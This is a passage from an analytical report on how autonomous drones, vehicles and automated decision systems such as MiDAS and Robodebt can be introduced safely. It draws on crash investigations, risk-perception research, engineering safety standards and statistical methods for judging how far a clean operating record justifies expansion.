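Supporters of the proposal reply that pilots can keep priority over drones by broadcasting their position. The FAA plans to define a cheap portable device for this, which would need no wiring and could work even in a glider. Most of the groups that GAO interviewed liked the idea. But the device isn't yet approved for general use, and tests in 2024 showed that the aircraft's structure and the device's position in the cockpit can weaken the signal. Some pilots also don't want a device that lets the authorities track them. A priority rule that takes effect before the device is on sale would penalise pilots for not having one.

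One drone company told GAO that extra sensors could make flying more dangerous, because a heavier drone does more damage in a collision. That is a trade-off on a 6 kg aircraft, but a camera or radar on the ground adds no weight to the drone. A radar that can't move is a serious drawback for a pipeline inspector, but less of one for a delivery company whose drones fly out and back from the same shop.

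GAO also describes an unnamed company whose drones, with FAA approval, listen for aircraft with microphones and steer away on their own. The company is probably Zipline, which has developed such a system. If so, the company with the most deliveries already does much of what the pilots are asking for, and the claim that their request is impractical looks weak, at least for fairly large drones.

The supporters' best argument is that the current rules prevent useful flights. CSIS criticizes the priority rule but still wants Part 108 adopted. It points out that after Hurricane Helene cut off towns in North Carolina in 2024, drones searched for survivors and blocked roads, but the line-of-sight rule restricted many of the flights that could have helped most. The case for replacing waivers is strong, but the FAA could allow these flights and still require drones to give way to crop dusters.

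In January 2026 the FAA reopened comments on right of way and on the devices that make aircraft visible to drones, so it may have changed those provisions. The public will not know until the agency publishes the final rule.

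## Does public visibility make autonomy safer?

The drone rules account for how many people a crash could hit but not how many would hear about it, though publicity can still affect safety. The reason for starting out of public view is the fear that one notorious accident will turn people against a useful technology. But some people think companies should start in public view, because they correct faults sooner when outsiders can see them. The known cases better support starting in public view, though investigators and regulators did most of the correcting, not the public.

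### Dread and unfamiliar risks

The argument for starting AI autonomy out of public view draws on research into how people judge danger. In *Perception of risk*, the psychologist Paul Slovic (1987) reviewed studies in which people rated dozens of hazards on qualities such as how new or how controllable they were. The ratings fell into two broad groups. One, which Slovic called "dread", covers hazards that people can't control, that could kill many at once, or that burden people who get none of the benefit. The other, unfamiliarity, covers hazards that are new, hard to observe or slow to do harm.

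Lay people judged a hazard riskier mainly when they dreaded it, while experts' judgements followed the number of deaths per year. Among 30 activities and technologies, members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power the riskiest, but experts ranked it 20th.

Slovic also argued that people treat an accident as a signal of what may come. A train wreck can kill many people and cause little wider alarm, because people think they understand trains. People may take a small accident in an unfamiliar technology as a sign that nobody has it under control. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 killed nobody at the time, yet it led to tighter regulation and stronger opposition to nuclear power. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn, Slovic and colleagues, 1988) developed this idea into a general account of why risks that experts consider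 minor sometimes have major social effects.

Driverless cars are unfamiliar and pedestrians have no control over them, so the public would probably take a fatal crash as a strong warning about the technology. How much that reaction would damage the industry is less clear. Even Three Mile Island is an ambiguous precedent, because American utilities had been cancelling reactor orders for years before the accident.

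### Uber in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. It was probably the first self-driving car to kill a pedestrian, though it did not meet the test for autonomy because an Uber employee sat at the wheel.

According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving, and relied on the operator to prevent a collision. The operator's phone was streaming a television show, and she looked up about a second before the car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

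Uber stopped all testing on public roads the day after the crash. A week later, Arizona's governor suspended Uber's permission to test in the state, and in May the company closed its Tempe operation. Uber resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 miles per hour, and was still confined to that loop when the NTSB reported on the crash in November 2019. A year later, Uber sold its self-driving business to Aurora, the self-driving truck developer.

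Some rivals, including Toyota, paused their own road tests. Waymo, the company working closest to the scene, carried on next door to Tempe in the Phoenix area despite the public alarm. It opened driverless rides to the public there 31 months after the death. The public reacted much as Slovic's work would predict. Soon after the crash, the American motoring association AAA found that 73% of drivers were afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car, up from 63% a few months earlier. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019) reports that some critics asked why one death got so much attention in a year when cars killed almost 6,300 American pedestrians.

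### Cruise in San Francisco

The other test came on 2 October 2023, and this time the car had nobody at the wheel. A human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The robotaxi braked, ran over her and stopped. Its sensors did not detect that she was underneath, so it pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

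News reports covered the crash but not the dragging. Cruise said its car had stopped as it was supposed to, according to the Los Angeles Times (2023). The California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) records that the video Cruise showed state officials the next day ended at the first stop. The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency, which Smart Cities Dive identifies as the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permit because it considered the cars unsafe and because Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then halted its driverless cars nationwide.

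The written report Cruise had sent to NHTSA also left out the dragging. The outcome was a $500,000 criminal fine, a compliance programme and three years in which prosecutors could revive the charge, according to the Justice Department's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Cruise also paid California's utilities commission $112,500, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*.

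GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand (Mathews, 2024, *General Motors to stop funding its Cruise robotaxi business*). Cruise was already losing a great deal of money before the crash, so the crash probably hastened GM's decision but wasn't the only cause.

San Francisco's public broadcaster KQED reported at the time that the suspension applied only to Cruise, and its main competitor, Waymo, kept running. By September 2026 Waymo served 14 cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026).

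Neither crash halted the industry. Regulators distinguished between companies, and the two they punished had not merely been unlucky. That is reassuring for a careful company, but each crash had only one direct victim. If a driverless truck hit a full coach, the reaction might be much broader.

### The case for starting in sight

The best evidence that outside scrutiny leads to correction is how Uber's conduct changed after Tempe. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company caught 18 operators breaking its rule against using a phone, and it retrained nine and dismissed nine. During the same period it cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, which allowed it to run more cars.

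After the crash, Uber put the second person back in the car and fitted cameras that sound a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds. It left Volvo's emergency braking switched on and set up a separate safety department. In Uber's simulation of the crash, its newer software braked more than four seconds before the point of impact and avoided the woman. A company would fix its software for the one crash that everybody knew about, so the simulation deserves less weight than the changes to staffing and supervision. After the NTSB's findings, Uber also promised to publish more safety information (Laing, 2020, *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture*).

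However, a death brings investigators even when the public isn't watching, as it does in mines, so we can't tell from Tempe how much of the correction was due to publicity. Waymo's troubles in 2026 are better evidence, because officials acted on patterns of bad driving on public streets instead of a single death. According to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses, and some drove through construction zones at speed. Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended its freeway service within about eight months of opening it to the public.

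NHTSA's head also told developers to stop their cars from interfering with emergency vehicles (Claims Journal, *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says*, 2026). The agency now plans to define the driving skills an autonomous vehicle must have, with tests to measure them. Firefighters and school bus drivers could report these problems because they work on the same streets.

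Publicity can also make a company less honest. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate its conduct concluded that the company's leaders had been fixated on correcting the media's impression that their car caused the crash. As a result, they failed to tell officials plainly that the car had then dragged the pedestrian. Public attention gave Cruise a reason to slant its account, and a regulator with access to the full video had to correct it.

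### What operators have to report

Since 2021, an NHTSA order has required companies to report crashes. The current version, explained in NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, requires a company to report an automated vehicle's crash within five days if anyone is killed or taken to hospital, a pedestrian or cyclist is hit, an air bag goes off or a vehicle needs a tow. The company must report less serious crashes the following month if, for example, the damage is likely to exceed $1,000.

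The order was stricter until June 2025. Companies had one day to report the worst crashes and had to report every crash involving an automated driving system. NHTSA says the one-day deadline kept staff on call at weekends, while its own follow-up often came several days later. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* supports extending the order and calls mandatory reporting essential.

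NHTSA publishes the reports but not the miles each fleet has driven, so the data can't be used to calculate a crash rate. The gap is smallest for robotaxi operators. California's utilities commission publishes data on their rides and mileage, the source of Hubbard's totals for Waymo, and Waymo voluntarily publishes a comparison of its crashes with those of human drivers.

The federal order also applies to driverless trucks on public roads. Beyond that, truck developers publish much less, mostly mileage or hours in company announcements. In 2019 the NTSB recommended that NHTSA make safety self-assessments compulsory for companies testing on public roads. They remained voluntary, and Kodiak went six years between two of its assessments. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association complains that developers make safety claims without having to publish the data behind them. Its members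 could lose work to driverless trucks, so it has a motive to object, but its complaint is fair about mileage and safety evidence, though weaker about crashes.

Mines publish the least safety data. The federal order covers only roads open to the public, so it excludes mine haul roads and presumably the private oilfield roads where Kodiak runs its driverless trucks. Western Australia's regulator publishes summaries of some incidents without hours or distances, and manufacturers publish distances with few details of the incidents. An outsider can therefore learn much more about a robotaxi that scraped a parked car than about a mine truck that slid out of its lane.

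### Hidden and harmful

A system that the public rarely sees can still do serious harm. In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to find fraud. The program compared claimants' records with employers' records and sent a questionnaire when they didn't match, often to an online account that the claimant no longer used. If the claimant didn't answer in time, the program recorded fraud and added penalties, and the state collected the money by taking wages and tax refunds.

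The state later acknowledged that no human had double-checked MiDAS's conclusions, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants*. The system therefore met the test for autonomy. The agency also used it to re-examine old claims, so some people had to answer for benefits they had received as far back as 2007.

Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017) reports that the state, after a full review, reversed about 53,000 (85%) of the 62,784 fraud accusations MiDAS had made against 49,910 people by August 2015. Of the accusations that no person had reviewed, 93% were wrong, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*.

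The program issued automatic fraud findings for almost two years. The people accused were the first to know that something was wrong, but each saw only one case. In February 2016, 28 months after the program started, the state auditor found that fraud findings had been upheld in only 8% of appeals, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). Two months later, the auditor found that the agency had not properly notified people, so many had missed their chance to appeal. Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017) reports that the state then agreed to safeguards, including time to respond.

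Compensation took much longer. The State of Michigan (2022) announced a $20 million settlement for people whose property it had seized, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024. Only about 8,100 people were eligible, according to the AI Incident Database.

Australia made a similar mistake on a larger scale. Its welfare department compared the annual income people had reported to the tax office with the fortnightly income they had reported when claiming benefits. If the figures differed and the person did not supply payslips, the program spread the annual income evenly over 26 fortnights and calculated a debt. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits in the second half. The program would count A$1,000 of income in every fortnight, including those when the person earned nothing, and demand repayment.

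Staff used to check about 20,000 mismatches a year. Australia's automated scheme, known as Robodebt, handled about that many a week at its height. The judge who approved a class-action settlement in 2021 found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission, which reported in 2023, heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving demands.

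Robodebt is more troubling than Michigan's case because its errors became public early. Newspapers were reporting false debts by January 2017, a few months after the national launch. Despite the bad publicity, the government kept averaging incomes for almost three more years, until November 2019, when it was about to concede in court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful.

Both systems followed simple rules rather than learning from data. Anyone with payslips and a calculator could find Robodebt's error. Comparable mistakes by a learned model would probably be harder to catch, because even its operators might not be able to explain a particular decision.

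### Who can see, and who has agreed

These cases involve different audiences, and a system can be in plain view of one and invisible to another.

| | General public | Regulators and auditors | People exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Robotaxi** | Sees it daily | Get crash reports within days | See the car coming |
| **Mine truck** | Seldom sees it | Get reports of serious incidents | Follow it on a screen |
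| **MiDAS** | Knew little of it | Audited it after two years | Saw the accusation, if the notice reached them |

Public visibility seems to matter less for safety than visibility to regulators or to people working near the system. The dragging in San Francisco came to light because a regulator had the video, and mine workers avoid collisions because their screens show where the trucks are going. If none of these three groups can see a system, as may be true of an unreleased AI model, the fewest people can report its faults.

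Mine workers, unlike passers-by, have also agreed to some of the risk. Slovic cites a 1969 estimate by the engineer Chauncey Starr that people accept risks about a thousand times greater from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from hazards imposed on them. Later studies suggested that control, familiarity and fairness explain part of that gap. Regulators allow a much smaller gap. Britain's Health and Safety Executive sets the highest acceptable yearly risk of death at 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for the public.

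A mine worker's agreement has limits too. The driver of the water cart in Western Australia had agreed to work among driverless trucks, but could not have accepted the risk of a turn that nobody had marked on the road. Some workers also can't easily afford to leave. The woman in Tempe had accepted only the ordinary risk of crossing a road, and welfare claimants could not refuse the software without giving up the benefit.

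Consent may justify exposing trained workers to somewhat more risk than passers-by. But people can only consent to a risk they know about, so a mine operator that relies on its workers' consent owes them at least as much information about failures as a robotaxi company owes the public.

### How strong the evidence is

The Uber and Cruise crashes are good evidence that a visible crash can badly damage the company responsible. No driverless car crash is known to have stopped the whole industry, so the main reason for starting out of public view, that a visible crash could do so, is still a prediction based partly on nuclear power.

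There is better evidence for the benefit of starting AI autonomy where the public can see it, but mainly in cases where someone could compel a response. The NTSB could investigate Uber's testing programme in detail, and California could suspend Cruise's permit. Robodebt's critics had press attention but no such power, and the scheme continued until a court case forced the government to act.

It is harder to say whether hidden systems are more dangerous on average. Michigan's failure is known because lawyers and auditors eventually exposed it. Hidden systems that work well, or whose victims never find out, leave no such record, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from the known cases.

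## How do engineering standards turn consequence into requirements?

A company that wants to run a new machine without a driver has no accident record for it, so its engineers have to estimate how much harm a fault could do. Established methods for cars, industrial plants and aircraft turn that estimate into a requirement. Their scales differ, but all of them require rarer faults or stricter design work when the possible harm is worse.

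### Grading a brake failure

ISO 26262 is the main safety standard for electronics and software in mass-produced road vehicles, including trucks and buses since its 2018 edition. Engineers who follow it list the ways a system could malfunction, pair each malfunction with driving situations, and grade each pair on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere in this subject, and refers to the share of its time the vehicle spends in the situation. It runs from E0 to E4, with E4 for more than a tenth. Controllability runs from C0 to C3, where C3 means the people involved could hardly avoid the harm.

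A table in the standard converts the grades into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, from A (the least demanding) to D. *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (Becker, Yount and colleagues, 2018), a study for the US government, reproduces the table. The higher the level, the more rigorously the company must design, check and test the system. A combination of grades below A needs only ordinary quality management. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains that the table amounts to adding the grades, where a sum of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A.

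Suppose a loaded truck loses its brakes at highway speed. A crash would probably kill someone, the truck spends most of its time at that speed, and few drivers could avoid a collision. At the other extreme, a light electric cart loses its brakes at walking pace in a fenced yard where workers are nearby for much of the day.

| Fault | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
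| Highway truck loses all its brakes, driver aboard | S3 | E4 | C3 | D |
| Highway truck loses one brake circuit, driver aboard | S3 | E4 | C2 | C |
| Highway truck loses one brake circuit, nobody aboard | S3 | E4 | C3 | D |
| Yard cart loses its brakes, rider aboard | S1 | E4 | C2 | A |
| Yard cart loses its brakes, nobody aboard | S1 | E4 | C3 | B |
| Yard cart loses its brakes, nobody aboard, workers seldom near | S1 | E3 | C3 | A |

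The cart's last two rows show a trade that mine operators also made. Taking the person off the machine raises the level by one, and keeping other people away lowers it again. (Mine trucks themselves fall outside ISO 26262, because they aren't road vehicles.)

The cart's low grade depends on its weight as well as its speed. A loaded truck moving slowly through the same yard could crush a worker, so it would be S3 and, with a driver aboard, level C. *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (2026) applies the method to driverless vehicles in depots. It separates speeds below 10 miles per hour from speeds of 10 to 25, where an impact could be life-threatening, and distinguishes areas closed to pedestrians from open ones. A change in operating conditions therefore directly affects the grade.

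### Taking the driver out

Becker and colleagues graded a lane-keeping system. If the system steers too little and the car drifts out of its lane, the level is B with an attentive driver supervising and D if the driver is inattentive or absent. If it steers too sharply, the level is D in every case, presumably because even an attentive driver would have too little time to correct it. The researchers found no clear guidance in ISO 26262 on controllability for highly automated cars, some of which may have no steering wheel, so they assumed the worst grade, C3.

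Having nobody in the cab can also lower the grade. If a truck goes over a bank with nobody aboard or below, the severity is S0 and no level is required. The net effect of an empty cab depends on who else the truck could hurt.

*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes replacing the driver's reactions with how well the vehicle can fall back on its own resources and how easily people nearby can predict what it will do. This suits driverless vehicles better, but it is circular. According to *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020), engineers are supposed to grade a system without counting its internal safety mechanisms. If a spare set of brakes lowered the grade, the company could use those brakes to argue that its brakes didn't need to be so reliable.

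### Failure rates for industrial systems

ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems such as an emergency shutdown at a chemical plant. IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a safety function that works continuously or often, each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | About one failure in |
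|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 to 1 million hours |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 million to 10 million hours |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 million to 100 million hours |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 100 million to 1 billion hours |

Pilz's *IEC 62061*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, gives the same ranges for levels 1 to 3 in the related machinery standard.

The company considers the consequence of failure when it chooses a level. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010) describes several numerical and non-numerical methods for choosing, and which one to use depends on the industry and the circumstances. One method is to work backwards from a tolerable rate of accidents. Suppose a reactor would overheat and explode once in 10 years without a shutdown system, and the company will tolerate one explosion in 20,000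 years. The shutdown system may then fail no more than once in every 2,000 times it has to act. The standard rates systems that rarely act by failures per use instead of per hour, and one in 2,000 falls within SIL 3. If a smaller explosion were tolerable once in 2,000 years, the system could fail once in every 200 times, which is SIL 2.

These rates cover random hardware failures, such as a relay that sticks. The software company itemis explains that nobody can sensibly give a failure rate for a mistake in the software or the specification. The standard therefore also requires stricter development methods and more independent reviewers at each higher level.

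### One in a billion flight hours

For airliners, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sets a maximum rate for each severity of failure. A failure that could seriously injure or kill a few people other than the crew must occur no more than about once in 10 million flight hours. A catastrophic failure, which would kill two or more people and usually destroy the aircraft, must occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours.

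British regulators derived the limit of one per billion flight hours for Concorde in the 1960s. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours. They assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided that rate equally among them, which gave each failure a limit of one per billion hours. The limit therefore rests on rough, rounded figures, and the FAA says it isn't a target for the accident rate.

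Since no test programme lasts a billion hours, manufacturers combine the failure rates of parts. If a part fails once in a million hours, and there is at most a one-in-1,000 chance that its backup has already failed unnoticed, both will be out of action no more than about once in a billion hours. But the FAA generally forbids designs in which one failure could bring down the aircraft, however unlikely that failure is. It also won't accept a calculated rate if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

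### Looser limits for small aircraft

The FAA accepts much more frequent failures in small aircraft than in large ones. Its *System Safety Analysis and Assessment for Part 23 Airplanes* (2011) limits catastrophic failures to one in a million flight hours for a typical light aircraft with a single piston engine. The limit is one in 10 million for light aircraft with several engines or a turbine, one in 100 million for those above 6,000 pounds (2.7 tonnes), and one in a billion for small commuter airliners. The agency calls this approach the safety continuum and reaffirmed it in *Revision of Airworthiness Standards for Normal Utility Acrobatic and Commuter Category Airplanes* (2016).

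The limit for the lightest aircraft comes from the same kind of calculation as Concorde's, but one that starts from a higher accident rate. Single-engine aircraft flying in poor visibility had about one fatal accident per 10,000 hours. System failures caused roughly a tenth of those accidents, and the FAA assumed ten possible catastrophic failures in each aircraft.

Light aircraft carry fewer people, but that explains only part of the difference. With two people in a light aircraft and 200 in an airliner, the limits allow ten times as many expected deaths per flight hour in the light aircraft and a thousand times the risk to each occupant. The FAA argues that pilots' decisions cause most accidents in small aircraft and that better instruments could prevent some of them, but that owners won't buy instruments that have to meet an airliner's standard. It cites a demonstration programme in Alaska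 in which the graduated limits made new instruments affordable and accident rates fell. This argument is good for equipment that helps a pilot but weaker for equipment that replaces one, since nobody is left to notice when it fails.

Small size alone doesn't qualify an aircraft for the looser limit. The European Union's aviation safety agency plans to apply the one-in-a-billion limit to electric air taxis that carry passengers over congested areas, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness. Europe's drone rules apply the same reasoning to people on the ground, requiring more reliability over a suburb than over a field.

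### What the grades leave out

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions but not how well a system performs when nothing is broken (ISO, *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, 2018). Uber's software in Tempe, for example, made a misjudgement but did not break down. A separate standard, ISO 21448, deals with hazards that arise when a vehicle works as designed but perceives or decides badly. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska et al., 2026) compared standards against the known weaknesses of neural networks, such as poor performance in unfamiliar scenes, and found that ISO 26262 covered none of them and ISO 21448 covered several.

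ISO 21448 is harder to turn into a number, though. It recommends breaking an acceptable level of risk for the whole vehicle into targets for individual components, but *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) finds it vague about how to do so. According to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk*, Germany's rules for driverless vehicles also mistakenly cite ISO 26262 for matters that belong under ISO 21448.

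The severity scales also don't distinguish one likely death from many. One is enough for S3, so a truck that could hit a full coach gets no higher grade than one that could hit a lone motorist. Car makers also don't usually add up the risks, so a vehicle could be unacceptable even if each of its hazards is acceptable. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes an industry habit of checking that no single hazard is unreasonable, whereas the Concorde calculation at least began with a total for the whole aircraft.

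Engineering standards only partly address failures that share a common cause. The FAA requires manufacturers to check whether one fault could disable both a part and its backup, but only within a single aircraft. A failure rate per hour is the same whether a thousand vehicles fail one at a time over a year or all in one afternoon, and the second case could overwhelm the emergency services. In a small example of vehicles failing together, two Amazon drones fell in the same light rain.

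Similarly, none of these grades depends on how long a working system can go on making wrong decisions, although aviation rules do limit how long a broken part may go unnoticed. MiDAS, Michigan's fraud-detection program, made wrong decisions for almost two years. It would also have scored S0 on the car scale, and so needed no safety level, because a false accusation of fraud causes no direct physical injury. The scale doesn't account for lost wages, a lost right of appeal, or whether an error can be reversed, so an error that injures no one gets the same grade whether it can be corrected in a minute or never.

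### Arguing a grade down

The most serious objection to these grades, at least for cars, is that they depend on judgement, and companies have a financial interest in low grades. *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems* (Van Eikema Hommes, 2016) gives the example of a driver who leaves adaptive cruise control on while taking a tightly curved highway exit, where the radar fails to keep the car at a safe distance from the one ahead. A crash could kill (S3), but cars spend little time on exit ramps (E2), and the standard's examples suggest that most drivers would cope (C0 or C1). The failure therefore gets no safety level, although it is unclear what evidence supports the assumption about drivers.

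Honest assessors can grade the same situation differently. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) points out that they can measure exposure by how often a situation occurs or by how long it lasts. Suppose a truck crosses a railway once on every two-hour trip and takes 10 seconds to cross. Its exposure is E4 by frequency but E2 by duration. For a fault graded S3 and C3, that choice changes the level from D to B.

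Standards bodies and assessors try to make grading more reliable in several ways. ISO 26262 requires a hazard's level to come from its worst situation, so a lenient grade for the exit ramp doesn't determine the level if the same fault is more dangerous elsewhere. The German car industry's association has compiled statistics on how often common situations occur. Companies also grade in workshops and have colleagues review the results. In *SAFARI* (2026), a benchmark built from industrial hazard analyses, two safety engineers agreed on about 90% of the entries before they discussed their differences. That is encouraging, but they had trained together on the same rules and were reviewing existing analyses, so they could easily have made the same mistakes.

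Assumptions about human reactions are the hardest to check, because a company usually assigns grades before it has a finished design to test on people. Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly counter a malfunction in the 737 MAX's flight-control software, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Congress then told the FAA to emphasise clear documentation of failures and of pilots' response times. In its 2024 guidance, the FAA asks manufacturers to verify that crews will notice a warning and can act in time, and it doesn't consider numerical estimates of crew error feasible.

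Van Eikema Hommes suggests the stricter approach of grading on severity alone wherever reliable data on the other factors don't exist. The aviation industry already grades software this way. Some in the car industry object to the cost, and others reply that mass production would spread it over many vehicles. A bigger drawback for staging autonomy is that a haul truck in an almost empty pit would get the same grade as a freight truck on an interstate, so the mine would get no credit for keeping people away. An operator who controls the gate and records who enters has a much better case for a lower grade than one who relies on people reacting quickly.

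## How much does safe operation at one stage prove about the next?

Engineering standards limit how often a dangerous failure may happen, but a company still has to show that its machine meets them. Its main evidence is usually a clean record from the previous stage. That record can justify a modest step into similar conditions, but it is much weaker evidence for a large step or a step into new conditions.

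### 275 million miles without a death

In 2013, American road crashes killed 1.09 people for every 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock asked how many miles driverless cars would have to travel without killing anyone to show that they were at least as safe.

Suppose the cars are exactly as deadly as human drivers. If p is the chance of a death in any one mile, the chance of covering n miles without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is almost exactly e^(−pn) when p is tiny. For 95% confidence, we want a record that such cars would achieve only 5% of the time, or once in 20 attempts. Setting e^(−pn) equal to 1/20 gives:

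n = ln 20 / p = 3.00 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Waymo had driven 127 million miles by September 2025, which would be less than half the required distance even if nobody had died. Aurora's 440,000 miles are about a six-hundredth of it. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, instead of just showing that it is low enough, would take 8.8 billion miles.

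Injury rates are much easier to test than death rates, because human drivers cause about 70 times as many injuries as deaths. Four million miles without an injury would be enough to show, with 95% confidence, that an automated car injures people no more often than human drivers do.

The 95% means that cars as deadly as human drivers would fail the test 95% of the time, not that there is a 95% chance the cars are safe. A shorter test rules out much less. California requires 500,000 test miles from heavy trucks at each test stage, and a truck with 100 times the average death rate would have about a 58% chance of finishing them without killing anyone. Those miles are still useful for finding common faults.

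### Adding what engineers already know

The classical calculation leaves out everything engineers know about a car before it is driven. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) includes that knowledge. For example, engineers might be 90% sure that a car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers, perhaps because a simple backup system can always stop it. For the other 10%, which covers every worse possibility, the method assumes the case that testing would take longest to expose, a car only just more dangerous than a human driver.

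The odds then start at 9 to 1 in the car's favour, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1. Every death-free mile improves the odds slightly, because a dangerous car is a little less likely than a safe one to complete it without a death. The odds reach 19 to 1 after 69 million such miles, a quarter of the classical figure. But if the engineers started only 10% sure, the car would need 476 million miles, far more than the classical figure.

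Lorenzo Strigini, who worked on that study, doesn't think it overturns RAND's conclusion. In a post quoted by Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, he said the conclusion is right for anyone whose only evidence is accident-free driving.

### The confidence horizon

Most companies can't drive even 69 million miles before a launch. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) therefore calculate the chance that a fleet will get through a limited further period without a mishap, rather than estimating an accident rate for a vehicle's whole life. If the chance is high enough, the fleet runs for that period. If it has no mishaps, that record supports a longer period.

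The method needs one judgement at the start: the engineers' confidence, θ, that the system has no design fault that could cause a mishap. Suppose the system has completed n trips without one and the company wants to run m more. If the system does have a fault, the fault causes a mishap on any given trip with some unknown probability q. The chance of m more clean trips is then at least the lowest value that this fraction takes for any q between 0 and 1:

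[θ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)ⁿ]

The numerator is the chance that the system completes all n + m trips cleanly, and the denominator is the chance that it completes the first n cleanly. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) proved in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* that no other set of beliefs about possible faults gives a lower answer, so nobody has to guess q.

If θ = 0.9 and a system has completed 1,000 clean trips, with another 1,000 to come, the fraction is lowest when q is about one in 1,400. A system with that fault had a 49% chance of completing the first 1,000 trips without a mishap, so the clean record cuts the chance that the system is faulty from 10% to about 5%. A faulty system has a 51% chance of a mishap in the next 1,000 trips, which makes the overall risk 2.6%. The chance of another 1,000 clean trips is therefore at least 97.4%.

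A more frequent fault would probably have appeared already, and a rarer one would probably not appear in another 1,000 trips. The worst case is a fault with a frequency between the two, and it gets worse as the company considers more future trips.

| Future trips compared with past clean trips | Lowest chance of no mishap, with 90% prior confidence |
|---|---|
| A tenth as many | 99.6% |
| The same number | 97.4% |
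| 3 times as many | 95.1% |
| 5 times as many | 94.0% |
| 10 times as many | 92.7% |
| No limit | 90% |

The confidence horizon is how much further a system may operate before the chance of a mishap exceeds an agreed limit. If the limit is 5%, the table gives a horizon of about three times past operation. Bishop and colleagues mostly use five times in their examples, which strictly requires 92% prior confidence. The risk over all the stages together can exceed the 5% limit set for each one, but it can't exceed 10% if the engineers' 90% confidence is justified.

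### How the horizon limits a fleet

The horizon is an amount of operation, so a bigger fleet reaches it sooner. If the horizon is three times past operation, a fleet of constant size that has run cleanly for one year may run for three more. But if the company adds the same number of vehicles every month, total operation grows roughly with the square of time. The total then quadruples by the end of the second year, so the fleet may run for only about one more year.

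Bishop and colleagues apply this to an imaginary vehicle fleet on a closed site, with a horizon of five times past operation. The operator runs five vehicles for two years, then starts adding ten a month, and the horizon immediately drops to about 10 months. If the operator adds only three a month for the first year, the horizon never falls below about 15 months, which leaves more time to react if something looks wrong.

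They also work through a cautious start for road cars. Suppose developers are 80% confident that their car has no more than one accident in 100 million kilometres, and accept a 10% chance of a mishap during testing. Past operation again supports three times as much future operation. One car may run for a month, then three for the next month and nine for the month after. The total is then 13 car-months, which supports another 39, or a little over four months for nine cars.

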